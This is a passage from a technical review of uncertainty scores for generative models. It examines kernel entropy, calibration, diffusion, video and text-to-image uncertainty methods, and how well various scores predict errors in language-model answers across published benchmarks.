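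The other omission is calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) leaves it out because neither stated confidence nor agreement between samples is reliable as a probability. But even a calibrated score that ranks well overall can be useless for a particular decision. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. This confidence is perfectly calibrated and, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, has a pooled AUROC of 0.95, yet it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

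Improving calibration can also make the ranking worse. Amit and colleagues tested a method that sorts outputs into bins by score and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. It had the lowest calibration error of the methods they tried but worsened the ranking. One cause is that outputs in the same bin become tied. In the five-output example, putting A, B, C and D in one bin and E in another lowers AUROC from 0.83 to 0.75. A practical solution is to keep the original score for ordering and use the calibrated one where a probability is needed.

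A decision that depends on costs requires a probability. If an unnoticed error costs \$20 and a check costs \$2, checking pays whenever the probability of an error is above 2/20, or 10%. If a score is half the true probability, a team using it would check only outputs whose true error probability is above 20%. Each output with a 15% chance of error would go unchecked at an expected cost of \$3, when a check would have cost \$2. The team could fix this by recalibrating the score on a few hundred graded outputs, but would have to repeat this whenever the model or the mix of inputs changes.

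## How well the scores predict loss for images and audio

Gruber and Buettner tested their scores on images of handwritten digits and on synthetic speech before testing them on text. The correlation between score and loss was about 0.95 for the digits and about -0.95 for the speech. Both experiments used the same kernel for the loss and the score, so part of the correlation follows from the definitions. The relationship was much weaker in tests from 2025 and 2026 that used other measures of quality.

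### Handwritten digits

The image models were conditional diffusion models, which draw a requested digit by removing noise from a random image step by step. Gruber and Buettner trained one model on each of their 20 InfiMNIST training sets, had every model draw 20 images of each digit, and compared the images with an RBF kernel. (They set $\gamma$ to 1/728 "since each image has 728 pixels". A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, but the difference hardly matters.)

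InfiMNIST can supply any number of correct images, which made it possible to compute MMD² as well as the kernel score. The table shows how each uncertainty score correlated with each loss.

| Uncertainty score | Kernel score | MMD² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel entropy of one model | about 0.95 | much weaker |
| Distributional variance across models | much weaker | about 0.95 |

The two high correlations held throughout training, but each compares digit classes and so is based on only ten points. For ten independent points, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Repeating the calculation at later epochs adds little evidence, because a model barely changes from one late epoch to the next. Both scores are also the same for every image of a digit, so they can rank 8s against 1s but not one 8 against another.

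With a polynomial kernel instead of the RBF kernel, the distributional variance had a strong negative correlation with the kernel score.

### Synthetic speech

For speech, Gruber and Buettner trained Glow-TTS, a text-to-speech model from 2020, on 90% of LJSpeech, which contains 13,100 recordings of one woman reading aloud. Every 2,000 training steps, they generated ten recordings of each of 100 test texts and compared the waveforms with a Laplacian kernel. The correlation across these 100 texts is less likely to be due to chance than the one across ten digits.

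Kernel entropy started very low and rose until about 10,000 steps. The authors attribute the low start to the model's first recordings, which were very short. After that point, kernel entropy had a strong negative correlation with the kernel score, so texts with more varied recordings tended to have lower loss. The authors explain this by saying that the model predicts narrower distributions for texts it has fitted badly. They also list the negative correlation as a limitation of their work and a reason not to expect guarantees in new settings.

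A few dozen texts with real recordings would be enough to find the sign for a given model, but the sign would need checking again after retraining the model or changing the kernel.

It is also unclear how much this loss has to do with what a listener hears. With the authors' setting of $\gamma$, the similarity of two recordings is roughly

$$k(x,y)=\exp(-\text{average absolute difference between the waveforms})$$

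Delaying a recording by a few thousandths of a second can turn peaks into troughs, so the direct distance between the original and the delayed copy can be large even though they sound the same. Stretches of silence, however, always match. Direct distances are still used. For example, *Robust Training of Singing Voice Synthesis Using Prior and Posterior Uncertainty* (2025) trains a small network to predict the squared error between real audio and the model's reconstruction of it.

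### What follows from the definitions

Let $H$ be the kernel entropy for an input and $A$ the average similarity of the sampled outputs to the reference. The definition of the kernel score then becomes

$$S=-H-2A$$

The sign of the correlation therefore depends on what $A$ does as $H$ changes. The table works this out for three invented inputs.

| Kernel entropy $H$ | Loss if the model is right ($A=-H$) | Loss if $A=-H/2$ | Loss if $A$ is always 0.1 |
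| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with $H$ | 1 | undefined | −1 |

If the similarity to the reference, $A$, hardly varies, the correlation is close to −1 whether the outputs are good or bad. For example, if $A$ varies independently of $H$ and its standard deviation is about a sixth of that of $H$, the correlation is −0.95. Waveform distances could easily produce such a correlation, since a generated recording is rarely aligned in time with the real one.

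The pattern for the digits also follows almost entirely from the definitions. Write $N$ for the noise, which is the kernel entropy of the correct images, and $V$ for the distributional variance. If the bias is zero, the bias–variance decomposition gives these averages over trained models:

$$\mathbb E[H]=N-V,\qquad \mathbb E[S]=N+V,\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{MMD}^2]=V$$

The last equation implies that distributional variance tracks MMD² perfectly when there is no bias. In the experiment, the bias was small and reached its minimum after about five epochs, so a correlation near 0.95 is unsurprising.

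Kernel entropy and the kernel score share the term $N$, which describes how much real images of a digit differ from each other. If $N$ varies six times as much between digits as $V$ does, and the two are unrelated, then kernel entropy has a correlation of 0.95 with the kernel score and −0.16 with MMD². Variance has a correlation of only 0.16 with the kernel score. This calculation reproduces the whole table of results for the digits without assuming that either score can detect a bad image.

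For a perfect generator, kernel entropy and kernel score have a correlation of exactly 1 across the digits, even though variance and MMD² are zero for every digit and there are no errors to predict. Gruber and Buettner warn in a caption that comparing kernel scores between classes isn't meaningful, because the best possible value differs from class to class, but their correlation relies on that comparison.

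The same equations allow a negative correlation. If $V$ varies more than $N$, inputs on which the models disagree have a low $H$ and a high $S$, as the authors describe for speech. The polynomial kernel may have similarly reversed the other relation. Under that kernel, images with more bright pixels have higher similarities to every image, so digits that take more ink probably have both a larger $V$ and a much lower $N$.

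In the experiments, the bias was small, unlike in the mode-collapse experiment below, and the kernel entropy of a single model was close to that of real digits. The algebra guarantees neither result, but both show only how well the diffusion models fitted the data. Testing whether the score detects bad outputs requires a loss that does not contain the score. For digits, a classifier trained on real images could check whether each drawn 8 is recognisable as an 8. For speech, a recognition program could transcribe each recording and count the wrong characters. Either loss could also differ between outputs for the same input.

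*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) uses such a loss for speech, the character error rate of a transcript. It compares this with the entropy of text-to-speech models that generate speech as a series of tokens. When the text contained complicated repetitions, uncertainty was high for some skipped characters but fell during other errors. The character error rate is itself imperfect because the speech recogniser makes mistakes and does not detect misplaced pauses, so people also checked some of the recordings.

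### When one digit is rare

In mode collapse, a generative model fails to cover part of the data, usually a small group. To provoke it, Gruber and Buettner cut the digit 0 to about 1% in each training set and retrained the diffusion models.

After about five epochs, the models began to fail on 0. MMD² and the bias rose, but the distributional variance kept falling, as it would if training were going well. The models, trained on 20 different data sets, failed in much the same way, so comparing them did not reveal the failure. The result was the same with Laplacian and polynomial kernels.

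In separate runs, the digits 2 and 3 had only about 60 training images each, against about 6,000 for every other digit. Neither digit collapsed, although the bias was still higher than with normal training data. Counting training examples can therefore identify groups worth checking, but not which of them have failed. The published curves for digit 0 cover MMD², bias and variance but not kernel entropy. Kernel entropy would have been low too if the collapsed models drew very similar images, but it might have been high if they drew a mixture of other shapes.

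### Bayesian uncertainty for single images

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, give each image its own score, which the scores above can't do. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image. Their method keeps the noise fixed, changes the model slightly, and measures how much the image changes in meaning:

1. Generate the image as usual from some random noise $z$.
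2. Approximate the posterior over the weights of the model's last layer with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. This is the Laplace approximation, and it requires no retraining.
3. Draw five sets of weights from it and generate an image from the same $z$ with each.
4. Convert the images to vectors with CLIP, an embedder for pictures and text.
5. Compute the entropy of a normal distribution fitted to the vectors.

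If $v_d$ is the variance of coordinate $d$ and $\sigma^2$ is a small constant, the score is

$$u(z)=\frac12\sum_d\log\!\big(2\pi e\,(v_d+\sigma^2)\big)$$

It is a form of ensemble spread in which the members differ only in their last layer. In the two main models, that layer has fewer than 20,000 of more than 400 million weights. Keeping the noise fixed matters because different noise should produce different pictures, and this variety is not a sign of error.

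The authors call step 4 a semantic likelihood. When they skipped it and compared pixels, the score mostly picked out images with cluttered backgrounds. They saw the same behaviour in BayesDiff, an earlier method that also uses the Laplace approximation but tracks uncertainty pixel by pixel. The probability that the diffusion model assigned to an image was higher for simple pictures with clean backgrounds, and choosing images by it was no better than choosing at random.

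Jazbec and colleagues tested the score by generating 12,000 images, keeping the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty and measuring the quality of that set in three ways. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and a lower value is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space occupied by real images. Recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones, so it reflects variety.

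The table shows results for UViT, a diffusion model that generates 256 × 256 images from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the precision of the 2,000 discarded images, calculated by assuming that the precision under random selection equals that of all 12,000 images.

| Images kept by | FID | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Precision of discarded images (%) |
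| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 | 61 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 | 57 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 9.20 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 57 |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 45 |
| Rarity | 8.37 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 30 |
| Realism | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 14 |

Generative uncertainty clearly improved on the two earlier uncertainty scores, which work on pixels. But 45% of the images it discarded still counted as realistic, compared with 64% of those it kept. The filter removed about 23% of the unrealistic images and 12% of the realistic ones, while random removal would have taken 17% of each. The score is useful for cleaning a large collection, but it is weak evidence about any one picture. The images with the highest uncertainty were much worse, and in most of the 25 shown in the paper it is hard to tell what the picture depicts.

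Realism and rarity measure how far an image lies from real images in feature space, so they are not uncertainty scores in the usual sense. Precision also depends on these distances, so part of the two scores' lead comes from their similarity to the metric, as with kernel entropy and the kernel score. Realism and rarity also reduced variety the most. Generative uncertainty had only a modest rank correlation with rarity (0.38) and realism (−0.27), and combining it with rarity lowered the FID further, to 7.56.

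FID describes a whole set of images, so it is not a per-output loss, and a filter can improve it by changing the mix of classes. Average uncertainty differed considerably between ImageNet classes, and the paper attributes the lower recall to this difference. In its examples of black swans and Tibetan terriers, the most uncertain pictures within each class look worse, but the FID and precision results pool all the classes.

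The standard version adds 250 runs of the network to the usual 50, so it takes six times as much computation as generating the image alone. A faster version draws one set of weights and uses half as many steps for the additional image, which adds only 25 runs. On ADM, an older diffusion model, the faster version reached an FID of 10.36, compared with 10.14 for the standard version and 11.31 for random choice, so it is the sensible one to try first.

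Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, tested the same scores on flow matching, a method related to diffusion that moves noise towards an image along a learned velocity field. Their own score, UA-Flow, uses a network that predicts both the velocity and its variance, and adds up the variance along the path. They also came closer to a per-output test. For each data set, they measured the distance from each of 5,000 generated images to its third-nearest real image in feature space, then computed the Spearman correlation between that distance and each score. They did the same for small image patches.

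| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 128 pixels | ImageNet, 256 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative uncertainty, whole images | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| UA-Flow with CLIP, whole images | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty, patches | −0.57 | −0.32 | −0.47 |
| BayesDiff, patches | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| UA-Flow, patches | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

For whole images, the correlations lie between 0.24 and 0.44. They are a better guide to how well a score predicts a single image's loss than the 0.95 for digits, which is not directly comparable because it came from class averages and a different kind of correlation. De Vita and Belagiannis's aleatoric score had a correlation with the wrong sign on all three data sets. They designed it for diffusion, and Lao Beyer and Karaman had to adapt it to flow matching, so a score that works for one kind of generator may need retesting on another.

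An unusual picture can be far from real images and still be excellent. Discarding uncertain images raised precision but lowered recall. It improved the FID on ImageNet but worsened it on CIFAR-10, where it was already low. A user who wants variety could therefore lose more than they gain from filtering.

UA-Flow's main advantage is that it needs less computation. Generating a 256-pixel image takes 4.6 trillion arithmetic operations. Adding UA-Flow raises the total to 5.8 trillion, or 8.9 trillion with CLIP, compared with 31.4 trillion for generative uncertainty. But UA-Flow requires fine-tuning the model, which the Laplace method does not.

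### Text-to-image models

*EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) can score a prompt before a text-to-image model generates the full image. It uses models that contain several expert networks. The method sends the prompt through each expert separately, starting from the same noise, and measures how much their internal results differ after the first denoising step. A service could then reject a prompt with a high score without generating the full image.

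They scored 40,000 English image captions, divided them into four equal groups by uncertainty, and used CLIP to measure how well the finished images matched their captions. The average CLIP score fell steadily from 31.58 in the most certain group to 31.22 in the least certain. Aesthetic ratings and scores from a model of human preferences also fell. The uncertainty score put the groups in the right order, but the CLIP score dropped by only about 1%, so the uncertainty score would be of little use for deciding which ordinary English prompts to refuse. Two rival uncertainty scores did not give a consistent order.

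The difference between languages was far larger. Finnish translations of the captions had an average CLIP score of 16.41, compared with 31.39 for English, and their uncertainty was usually higher. Uncertainty distinguished Finnish prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 0.739, but this doesn't measure how well it separates good images from bad. It shows that the score responds to inputs the model can barely handle. Finnish prompts with the word "pizza", which is the same in both languages, often produced better-matching images than other Finnish prompts, and 47% of them fell in the group with the lowest uncertainty.

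### Video

In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) sampled videos repeatedly, much as answers are sampled to compute semantic entropy. A language model first writes ten more detailed versions of a prompt, and the video model, Cosmos-Predict2, generates ten videos for each version. The score is the entropy of the detailed prompts plus the average entropy of the videos. The loss depends on the CLIP similarity between the generated videos and the real video that the prompt describes.

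Higher uncertainty went with lower similarity on both data sets. The relation was statistically significant at the 99% level on Panda-70M but only at the 89.9% level on VidGen-1M, below the usual 95%. Even a weak relation can be highly significant in a large sample, so these levels don't measure how strong the relation is.

The choice of loss is another weakness. The authors ranked ten Panda-70M prompts by vagueness and compared four measures of video accuracy with that ranking. They adopted CLIP similarity because it was the only measure significantly related to vagueness, then used it to test an uncertainty score that includes vagueness. CLIP may well be the best of the four, since the others mainly compare visual detail. But even a flawless video generated from a vague prompt such as "a cat doing something" will rarely match one particular real video.

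A hundred videos per prompt is also far too many for most users. The authors could not test Google's Veo 3 this way because their access was limited to 5 to 20 videos a month.

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, train a video model for robots to output a confidence score for each small part of a frame, so they don't need repeated sampling. They compare these scores with the actual error in the model's compressed representation of the video. Confidence should fall as error rises, so a more negative correlation is better. Two versions of the model reached −0.373 and −0.172. A third had a positive correlation, which they attribute to a lack of training examples with large errors. It reached −0.130 when they limited it to errors below 0.2.

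They also checked whether their error measure agrees with standard measures of video quality. Its correlation was 0.73 with LPIPS, for which higher means worse, and −0.54 with SSIM, for which higher means better. Both signs are as expected. For PSNR, for which higher also means better, they report 0.83, although they write that the correlation should be negative. The minus sign may be missing, but the direction is worth checking before using this error as a stand-in for PSNR.

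## How well the scores predict errors in text

Kernel entropy ranked right and wrong answers better than other scores in almost all of Gruber and Buettner's 2024 comparisons on question answering. Different scores have done best in later comparisons with newer models and other tasks. Most of the disagreements come from the labels, the length of the answers, or the part of the output that a score compares.

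### The OPT results of 2024

Gruber and Buettner tested how well uncertainty scores predict which answers are wrong, using six OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 7,983 questions from CoQA and 17,943 from TriviaQA. They compared kernel entropy, computed using an RBF kernel and a small embedder, with predictive entropy, its length-normalised version, semantic entropy, lexical similarity and P(True). Kernel entropy had the highest AUROC for nearly every combination of model and data set.

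The paper's table of exact figures covers the version without an embedder, which counts shared two-token sequences. The table compares this version with lexical similarity, which also uses only the text.

| Model | TriviaQA, kernel entropy | TriviaQA, lexical similarity | CoQA, kernel entropy | CoQA, lexical similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | 0.520 | 0.582 | 0.593 | 0.535 |
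| OPT-350M | 0.602 | 0.577 | 0.623 | 0.591 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.629 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.700 | 0.618 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.702 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.638 |
| OPT-13B | 0.692 | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.641 |

They write that kernel entropy "strongly outperforms lexical similarity". That is fair for CoQA, where its average lead is 0.06. On TriviaQA, the average lead is below 0.01, two of the six comparisons are practically ties, and kernel entropy clearly does worse than lexical similarity with the smallest model. TriviaQA's very short answers contain few two-token sequences, which may explain the weaker result.

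The correctness labels came from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. The agreement rates of Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar imply that 11% of these labels were wrong on CoQA and 4% on TriviaQA. At those rates, if the labeling errors were random and half of the answers were incorrect, the measured AUROC of 0.700 for OPT-13B on CoQA would correspond to a true AUROC of about 0.76, and the 0.692 on TriviaQA would correspond to about 0.71.

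Random labelling errors would not change the order of the scores, but overlap labels also contain errors that depend on length. *The Illusion of Progress* found that these errors can lower semantic entropy's rank, so part of kernel entropy's lead over semantic entropy could come from the labels. But lexical similarity still did worse, even though one might expect these labels to favour it because it uses ROUGE-L itself.

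The comparison also had no baseline that used a single answer's probability, such as G-NLL, or the answer's length, and both later proved hard to beat. The OPT results are good evidence that, with these models and labels, kernel entropy made better use of ten or twenty samples than the other sampling scores of the time, but they don't show whether the samples were worth generating.

### Directional Concentration Uncertainty

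Some later tests of kernel entropy use another name for the score. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, for example, presents its score as a new alternative to semantic entropy. The method samples $N$ answers, embeds them as vectors, scales each vector to length 1 and averages them. The length of this average, $\bar R$, is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and smaller if they spread out. The method then fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere. Its concentration $\kappa$ rises with $\bar R$, and the uncertainty score is $1/\kappa$.

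The fitted distribution makes no difference to the ranking. If $\bar s$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different answers, then

$$\bar R^2=\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar s$$

and $-\bar s$ is kernel entropy with a cosine kernel. With ten answers and an average similarity of 0.6, $\bar R$ is 0.8. With an average similarity of 0.9, it is about 0.95. As long as every question gets the same number of answers, $1/\kappa$ and cosine kernel entropy put the questions in exactly the same order, so their AUROCs are equal.

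The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B on 300 questions each from TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, with ten answers per question. According to the abstract, the score matches or exceeds semantic entropy, which agrees with the OPT results. The labels again came from ROUGE-L, but with a threshold of 0.1. With 300 questions, half of them answered wrongly, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.80 is about ±0.05, so only large differences between the two scores would be reliable.

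A second experiment tested longer answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, using 150 questions with pictures from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The prompt instructed the model to state its chosen option in full, give its reasoning and contrast the option with the others. The paper reports that semantic entropy did much worse on this task and that the new score outperformed it.

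The proposed reason, that entailment works for short answers but not for long explanations, is plausible. Two explanations that choose the same option will each contain details that the other lacks, so neither strictly entails the other. If all ten explanations for every question end up in separate groups, semantic entropy is always $\log 10$, or 2.30, and can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

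The labels weaken this second result, though. The embedder CLIP supplied the vectors for the new score and also produced the correctness labels, by matching each explanation to an answer option. If CLIP places two different options close together, the score will be too low and the label may also be wrong. The sample has only 150 questions, so the interval around 0.80 is about ±0.07. A stronger test would compare the option chosen in the first line of each answer with the answer key.

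### Comparing grades or comparing explanations

Li and colleagues tested kernel entropy, also under another name, on much newer models that were grading students' work. The 14 models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as well as small open models. The 14 questions covered essays, chemistry, earth science, mathematics teaching and other subjects. Each model graded each answer five times, and a grade counted as correct if it matched the human one.

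Some scores used only the five grades. Others compared the whole responses, including any written reasons for the grade. One of these adds 1 to the kernel entropy computed with a cosine kernel.

The authors ranked the 14 scores within every combination of question, model and prompt, then averaged the ranks. Lower is better, and 7.5 is the middle rank. The last column ranks the scores by how little the ordering of students' answers changed as the number of gradings grew.

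| What the score measures | AUROC | C-index | Stability of the ordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the grades | 4.71 | 5.44 | 4.51 |
| Share of grades that differ from the most common one | 4.82 | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| Average dissimilarity, shared words | 6.97 | 6.69 | 3.86 |
| Average dissimilarity, entailment | 7.66 | 7.74 | 7.01 |
| Average dissimilarity, embeddings | 8.32 | 8.15 | 4.92 |
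| Semantic entropy by frequency | 9.95 | 9.70 | 12.84 |

Embedding-based kernel entropy ranked eleventh of the 14 scores by AUROC, and semantic entropy ranked last. But the top score, the entropy of five grades, is effectively a kernel entropy too. Five grades can split in only seven ways, and their entropy orders these splits exactly as kernel entropy with an exact-match kernel does.

| Split of five grades | Entropy of the grades | Kernel entropy, exact match |
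| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | −0.6 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | −0.3 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | −0.2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | −0.1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0 |

Kernel entropy of the grades would therefore have had the same AUROC as the winning score in every experiment. The gap between first place and eleventh came from comparing full responses instead of grades. Two responses that give the same essay 3 points and 2 points discuss it in similar terms, so an embedder places them close together despite the different grades. Anyone using kernel entropy on structured outputs should first extract the final answer, such as a grade, a number or a chosen option.

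Once a model grades accurately enough, though, Li and colleagues recommend switching from scores based on grades to scores based on whole responses. When they looked more closely at two of the data sets, scores based on grades did better for the weakest model, a small version of Stable LM 2, while scores based on whole responses did better for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that the stronger model writes more coherent reasons, which makes comparing them more informative.

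Ties may also contribute. Suppose a strong model gives the same grade five times for 90% of the students it grades correctly and for 80% of those it grades wrongly. Most pairs of a wrong and a correct grade are then tied, and a score that only detects whether the grades vary has an AUROC of 0.55. A score that compares the written reasons can break the ties, because the reasons still differ between runs. Two models and two data sets are too few to show where to switch between the scores, but trying both takes almost no extra work because they use the same five responses.

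Which score predicted errors best depended most on the questions, less on the model, and least on the way of prompting. A test on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to which score will work best on another, even with the same model.

### How many samples are enough

Li and colleagues also measured how quickly each score stabilizes. They computed each score from the first two gradings, then the first three, four and five, and checked how much the values and their ordering changed at each step. Scores that averaged a graded similarity over all pairs were among the most stable. Semantic entropy was the least stable by both measures, probably because one new response can either create a new group or join an existing one, depending on the entailment prediction.

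The change in the ordering is more useful than the relative change in a score, because the relative change depends on where the score's zero lies. If kernel entropy rises from −0.90 to −0.88, it changes by about 2%. Adding 1 to every score turns this into a rise from 0.10 to 0.12, which is 20%, without changing the ranking.

A score can stay steady as samples are added without being good at finding errors. The number of distinct grades changed very little, but it was worse at finding errors than the entropy of the grades. Similarity based on shared words gave the steadiest ordering but only a middling AUROC. The entropy of the grades did well on both steadiness and finding errors, which makes it the sensible default for this task with only five samples.

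For free-form answers, more samples may still help after the ordering looks settled, as they did for OPT-13B on CoQA. A practical way to choose the number of samples is to draw twenty answers to each of a few hundred graded questions, compute AUROC from the first three, five, ten and twenty, and stop where the gain no longer justifies generating more.

### Ratings across questions, code and constrained writing

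Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores on several kinds of task and summarised the results with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each combination of model and data set counts as a game, and the score with the higher AUROC wins it. If two scores have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the estimated probability that A beats B in a new game is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

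A score rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The average rating is 1,000. Ratings make it possible to combine experiments that tested different scores, which is awkward with average ranks.

However, Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win. Suppose score A beats score B by 0.01 AUROC in nine experiments and loses by 0.20 in the tenth. A's Elo rating would be about 380 points higher, although B has the higher average AUROC. A user who wants to avoid very poor results would need to look at the individual experiments too.

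The tasks were question answering with several judge models as graders, Python problems with unit tests, and writing text that satisfies constraints which a program can check. The main findings were:

- No score was best on every kind of task.
- Simple scores were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering.
- G-NLL did well on code. So did EigenScore, which measures how widely several outputs spread in the model's internal states.
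- P(True) did not stand out on any task.
- Giving more weight to tokens that seem important to the meaning usually made the ranking worse.

For code, EigenScore requires several complete programs for each problem and access to the model's internal states. G-NLL requires neither, so it is the obvious score to try first.

The result for P(True) conflicts with that of Ilia and Aziz, who found it the best of seven scores for Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions. Their labels came from people, which may explain part of the difference. Answers to ambiguous questions can also vary for reasons unrelated to error, so a score that assesses the particular answer may do better on them than one that measures the spread of all the answers.

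Ielanskyi and colleagues also conclude that dividing by length was harmful in practically every setting except one, in which they shuffled the words of a passage and checked whether the scores rose. This is hard to reconcile with their own counts for question answering, where length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three far more often than the ordinary version. The two summaries measure different things, since a score can reach the top three often and still lose many games when it doesn't, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. For short answers, the safest approach is to try both versions of semantic entropy, along with the one that ignores probabilities and counts answers.

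All the scores did poorly on models that were pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. In that group, even a random score won many of its games and so had a high rating. OPT models belong to this group, so the 2024 results come from a type of model that few people now use directly. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, however, Cox and colleagues found that the spread of answers predicted errors better for the base version than for the chat version. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflict, because they tested only short trivia questions, while the Elo ratings also include code and constrained writing, at which a pretrained model may fail almost regardless of the problem.

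### Long answers with exact labels

SALT, the benchmark of long answers by Amit and colleagues, tests how well scores pick out the wrong parts of an answer. Its six tasks, with 1,748 problems and about 55,000 separate entries in all, are:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, a large matrix made of all products of entries from two smaller ones
- predicting the output of a Python function
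- deducing which logical variables are true
- writing the complement of a DNA sequence
- listing all words of some kind in a passage, such as colours, in order

Replacing each DNA letter with its fixed partner requires no knowledge of biology, but the models' average precision on this task was only 37.8%, compared with 68.0% for predicting the output of code. Because more than half of all the entries come from the DNA task, the overall results are averages of the separate results for each task.

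The study compared many ways of turning token probabilities into a score, along with P(True) and stated confidence. Scores from token probabilities were significantly better than P(True) and stated confidence, which both rely on asking the model. Summing the log-probabilities of an entry's tokens gave the best ranking. This applies the idea behind G-NLL to one entry at a time. The study did not test scores that require several sampled outputs.

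The sum's advantage over the average makes sense for numbers. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.9. If those probabilities are accurate, a one-token entry is correct with probability 0.9 and a four-token entry with probability 0.66. The sum gives the longer entry four times the uncertainty, while the average gives both the same. In ordinary prose, extra tokens often only change the wording, so the sum can penalise a correct answer for being long. This difference between numbers and prose explains some of the conflicting advice about length normalisation.

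#### Single entries are hard to rank

The scores were much better at identifying wrong lines, such as rows of a matrix, than wrong entries. Among entries from the same answer, AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7. A reviewer using such a score to find wrong numbers in a table would often do little better than chance.

Part of the problem is that the benchmark checks each generated entry against the correct entry at the same position. If the correct list is "red blue green yellow" and a model writes "red green yellow", both "green" and "yellow" count as wrong, even though the model may have been rightly confident that the passage mentioned green. The only real mistake is leaving out "blue", and no token's probability could reveal the omission.

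Amit and colleagues also tried aligning the two lists before comparing them, and precision rose, especially for the logic task. They kept the strict comparison because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still a mistake. They suggest that shifts in position may partly explain the gap between lines and entries, which was small for DNA and much larger for listing words, where omissions are likely.

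Flagging lines or paragraphs therefore works better for someone reviewing long outputs. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles in which the model fills in a grid. Scores for rows or whole grids generally ranked outputs better than scores for individual cells.

#### Errors spread through an answer

Models were more accurate near the beginning of an answer than near the end. Earlier mistakes strongly predicted later ones. Once 15% of the previous entries were wrong, the next one was correct only about half the time.

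This could mean that hard problems produce many errors. An experiment tested this by editing the models' own partial answers to DNA problems, replacing correct entries with wrong ones or the reverse, and having the models continue. Adding errors lowered the accuracy of the next entry, and fixing errors raised it, so earlier mistakes do cause some of the later ones. Adding an error lowered accuracy two to six times as much as fixing one raised it.

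In the fitted model, the chance of getting the next entry right fell with length even when every earlier entry was correct, from 0.92 at the start to about 0.23 at the longest lengths. About 95% of that drop happened within the first 67 entries.

Position in the answer is therefore a useful predictor that requires no probabilities or samples. A score for parts of a long answer should have to predict errors better than position does, just as a score for whole answers should have to predict them better than length does.

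The same decline makes a fixed threshold risky. The average gap between the models' token probabilities and their accuracy grew from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a different accuracy late in an answer than early on. Calibrating against graded examples corrected much of this, but the calibrated scores were still poor at the very beginning of the answer.

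### What reasoning does to the scores

Amit and colleagues also compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size. In each pair, only one model was specially trained to reason. Separately, they prompted ordinary models to reason step by step. Both kinds of reasoning made the answers more accurate and the probabilities better calibrated, but made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

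The main text reports a 23.3% fall in AUROC, but an appendix gives much smaller median changes for each case. The last column shows what each change would do to an AUROC of 0.70.

| Change from an ordinary model and prompt | Fall in AUROC | 0.70 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step prompt | about 2% | 0.69 |
| Reasoning model | about 5% | 0.67 |
| Reasoning model with step-by-step prompt | about 11.6% | 0.62 |
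| Figure in the main text | 23.3% | 0.54 |

The medians are a better guide to a typical model, and a fall of 2% or 5% is not a serious problem. The direction of the change is more certain than its size.

The scores in this experiment used only the tokens of the final answer. A model tends to copy these from its reasoning with high confidence, whether or not the answer is correct, which probably explains much of the fall.

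Reasoning can be worth using even when it lowers AUROC. It improved precision by a median of about 78%, which would take a model from 40% correct to 71%. Without reasoning, that model could get at most 80% correct by answering only the half of the questions with the lowest uncertainty, even with a perfect score. With reasoning, it would get 71% correct on a randomly chosen half, and a mediocre score would raise this further. Reasoning also leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to find.

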